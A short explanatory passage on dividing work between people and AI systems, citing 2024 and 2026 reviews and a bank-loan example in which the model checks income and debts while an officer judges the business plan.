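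The division of work also seems to matter. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task from the start. The 2026 review found better results where people and AI divided the work. For a loan, the model could check the income and debts while the officer judges the business plan. But experiments that split the work may differ from the others in other ways, so the bank would need to try both arrangements on randomly chosen files.
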